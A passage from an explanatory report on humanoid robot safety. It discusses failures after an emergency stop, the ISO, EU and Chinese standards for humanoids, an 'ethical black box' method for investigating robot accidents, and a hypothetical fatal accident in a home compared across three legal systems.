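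A maker could easily underestimate how often a robot will fail to sit down after an emergency stop. People press the stop because something has already gone wrong, and a bad sensor or weak motor that made the robot lurch could also keep it from sitting down. Laboratory tests on a robot with no faults would miss this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found work on control systems that can cope with broken hardware and falls, but research on adapting the main safety standards lagged behind.

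### Agility's robot without a fence

On September 15, 2026, the Oregon company Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, while the Digit 5 is meant to work near people without barriers. It uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. The company says a software-based safety control governs its responses in real time.

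Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own plexiglass enclosure. Agility's approach to the emergency-stop problem seems sensible, but buyers need to know how often the robot fails to detect a person and how often it fails to sit.

The company's record so far doesn't show whether its robots are safe around people. They have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but it seems that most of those hours came from older models that had to work behind barriers. American factory workers have just under three recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, or about one per 65,000 hours. Even if the robots had injured no one in that time, this would not show that they were safer than ordinary factory work, let alone safe beside a child.

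Agility sees factories as the route into homes. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), a summary of his own Forbes article, Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months and considers the safety standards nowhere near ready. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has a commercial interest in this claim. Still, he makes a good point that a polished demonstration reveals little about how a robot will perform in a cluttered home with pets and bad light.

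Wheels would avoid much of the problem, because a robot on a wide, heavy base stays upright without power. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines with wheels. The main drawback is that a wheeled robot generally can't climb stairs, which matters less in a warehouse or an apartment than in a two-story house.

### The ISO standard and the EU's new machinery law

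ISO 25785-1 is the international standard meant for walking robots in industry. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that have to keep balancing. In September 2026 it was still unpublished and had no announced release date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarizes a guide prepared for the French publication Robot Magazine. The guide examined five ISO texts meant to cover humanoids and legged mobile robots, and none had been published.

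Even when it appears, ISO 25785-1 won't cover a robot that folds laundry in a family's living room. A different standard, ISO 13482, deals with service robots. Its current edition dates from 2014, and a new one was at the final approval stage in September. That makes it the closest thing to a finished text for home humanoids, though it was written for service robots in general. (ISO 10218, the standard for industrial arms, assumes a robot that stays upright without power.)

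The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027, before standards for humanoids are ready. It requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a machine to be stable enough not to fall over in use. Both requirements matter for humanoids, which can fall when stopped, but the regulation leaves it to makers to work out how to meet them. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has officially recognized, authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each humanoid maker has to show for itself that its robot complies.

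The regulation is stricter when a machine relies on "self-evolving" machine learning for a safety function. An outside body has to assess the machine before sale, and the maker must enable it to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Companies will probably argue that software that learned before the sale and doesn't change afterwards is not self-evolving. If authorities accept that argument, many humanoids could avoid the outside assessment even though nobody can fully predict how their software will behave.

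Le Fil Robotique points out that which rules apply to a robot depends on how the buyer uses it, not on what it looks like, so the same model could fall under different standards in a factory and a hotel. The regulation also excludes some household appliances that other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover, and lawyers could disagree about whether a humanoid that does housework counts as one of these appliances.

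In the United States, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked policymakers to favor voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. Agility would benefit from this approach, but voluntary standards also have a decent record with factory robots, since committees can revise them quickly. They work less well for families buying a robot, who have no safety engineer to insist on them.

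### China's nine planned standards

China has moved furthest toward binding rules specifically for humanoids. On December 2, 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced plans for nine mandatory national standards. Most of the coverage focused on the ethics standard. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports that it would require robots to keep identifying themselves as robots and to give users a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. Robots would need the user's consent before any intimate physical contact, and makers could not design them to encourage emotional dependence.

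The other eight projects matter more for injuries. They cover mechanical safety, electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine. MIIT (2026) asked for comments from December 3 to 9 on whether to begin the nine projects, although press reports have described the ethics standard as already a draft. The online digest AiSeek (2026) reports a drafting cycle of 18 months for each, which would take the work into mid-2028.

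By then there could be several hundred thousand humanoids in use. China built more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). The government is encouraging this growth. In August, MIIT proposed writing at least 100 standards for the industry by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes them as a way to help companies develop products and use them at scale, and to govern safety.

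The first six national standards, which take effect on April 1, 2027, reflect that priority. Sina (2026) reports that five set technical requirements for areas such as structure, perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers simulation testing. A robot could meet a performance target for recognizing objects and still fall badly, so the planned mechanical safety standard has to cover important risks that these six do not.

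China already has a national platform, launched in June by a standards committee under MIIT, that gives every humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code. Under the accompanying standard, anyone who replaces a key part must get permission, link the part to the code and test the robot again. Zhou (2026), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the committee's head, Xie Shaofeng, as saying that without trustworthy data, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective.

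By early June the platform had registered more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, including all of Unitree's. The planned standard on data recording could be more useful than the identity code, because the code can show who made a robot and who replaced its knee, but not what the knee was doing when the robot fell.

### How to investigate a robot accident

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, the British researchers Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) proposed investigating accidents involving robots in homes, hospitals, shops and streets as rigorously as air accidents. They had learned only from a newspaper report that a security robot in a mall had bruised a child's leg.

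One proposal is for every humanoid robot to carry an "ethical black box", a tough recorder modeled on aircraft flight recorders. It would store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, its joint positions, its battery level and network connection, and the main decisions its AI made. Once the recorder was full, new data would replace the oldest.

After an accident, a team of about five people would interview witnesses and compare their accounts with the recording. Three would be independent: an experienced lead investigator, an expert on how people interact with robots, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The other two would be a manager from the accident site and an engineer from the manufacturer. The team would then draw a diagram of causes, checking for each event whether the next one would have happened without it.

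The paper illustrates this with a fictional woman named Rose, who falls from a chair while reaching into a kitchen cupboard. Her care robot should call for help but doesn't. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to her home's sensors. Frequent cleaning with disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's own sensors, and Rose was too weak to call to it from another room. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it wouldn't have helped, because its signal went through the same hub.

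The diagram shows that without the connection, the robot couldn't have sent an alarm even if its sensors had detected the fall, so the team's first recommendation is a backup link through the mobile phone network. An investigator looking for someone to blame might have stopped at Rose's forgotten bracelet or the cleaner's disinfectant.

The example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works, since the same researchers invented both the method and the clues. They planned three staged accidents with real robots, in which volunteers would play victims, witnesses and investigators. Those would be a better test, although volunteers may be more honest than real witnesses because they have no job or lawsuit at stake.

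Investigating a humanoid's fall would also require a faster recorder than Rose's case did. A fall lasts only a second or two, so a device that samples joint positions once a second would capture almost nothing useful. Recording motor commands hundreds of times a second is easy enough for a short period, and the recorder could save the last minute whenever the robot detects a fall. Cameras and microphones are harder to justify because a robot in a home would record the family. China's planned ethics standard would also make companies delete stored data within set time limits and erase everything when they scrap a robot, so regulators would need an exception that preserves the data after an accident.

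The proposal's biggest weakness is that the team has no legal powers. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that Britain had no body to call after an accident with a social robot, so a family would have to contact the manufacturer. Tesla's conduct in the Florida case is a reason not to count on the manufacturer to investigate responsibly.

### If a humanoid killed a child at home

This example is hypothetical, and the predictions are inferred from existing law and current proposals. Suppose a family buys a 60-kilogram humanoid in the spring of 2027. That summer, a knee motor begins to fail while the robot is carrying laundry. The robot staggers, a parent presses the stop button, and it collapses onto a four-year-old, who dies. The parents blame the faulty motor, but the company blames the parent who pressed the button.

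| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely investigators | Consumer Product Safety Commission and local police | National product safety authority and police | Market regulator and police, with MIIT involved |
| Main safety rule | General duty to report dangerous defects; no binding humanoid standard | Machinery Regulation, or general product safety law if the robot counts as an excluded appliance | General product quality law; the planned humanoid standards would not be in force |
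| Fastest ready-made proposal | Wider restrictions if the robot is foreign; a voluntary standard if it is American | The new edition of ISO 13482 | Emergency rules based on the identity platform and the planned safety standards |

In the United States, the case would probably go to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because the National Transportation Safety Board deals with transport and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration with workplaces. A company must notify the commission within 24 hours of learning that its product may have a dangerous defect, and the commission could then seek a recall. Writing a binding standard would take much longer, because the law requires the commission to rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow it.

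If the robot were foreign-made, politicians would have a quicker option. The Federal Communications Commission could propose extending its import ban to models already on sale, as it did for some drones. It would legally have to cite national security, but a child's death would make the proposal much harder to oppose. The extended ban would not cover an American robot with the same faulty knee. For American robots, the most likely quick response would be the voluntary standard the industry prefers, which could at least address the stop button.

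In the EU, a national authority could order the model off the market and alert the other member countries. The new edition of ISO 13482 should be ready by then, if its approval goes smoothly, and the European Commission could recognize it as a way to comply with the law. The Commission can also write its own technical specifications if standards bodies are too slow. Either step would take months at least. The new Product Liability Directive would also help the parents get evidence from the maker. A few countries could go further. The Dutch Safety Board, for instance, has broad authority to run no-blame investigations outside transport.

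China would probably act first. After the Xiaomi crash, MIIT called in the carmakers within 18 days, and it could do the same with humanoid makers, most of which already use its platform. It could tell them to suspend sales to homes or update the software on every robot of that model, then speed up the mechanical safety standard. But officials might settle on a cause before anyone had properly investigated. If the ministry blamed the stop button and ordered makers to change it, thousands of robots could still have the faulty knee.

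Investigators in all three places would need the robot's record of the last few seconds before the fall to find out whether the knee or the button caused it. If the Machinery Regulation applied and the robot's safety software counted as self-evolving, the EU maker would have had to keep some of that data for a year. An American family would depend on whatever the company had chosen to record, and so would a Chinese family until the data-recording standard took effect.
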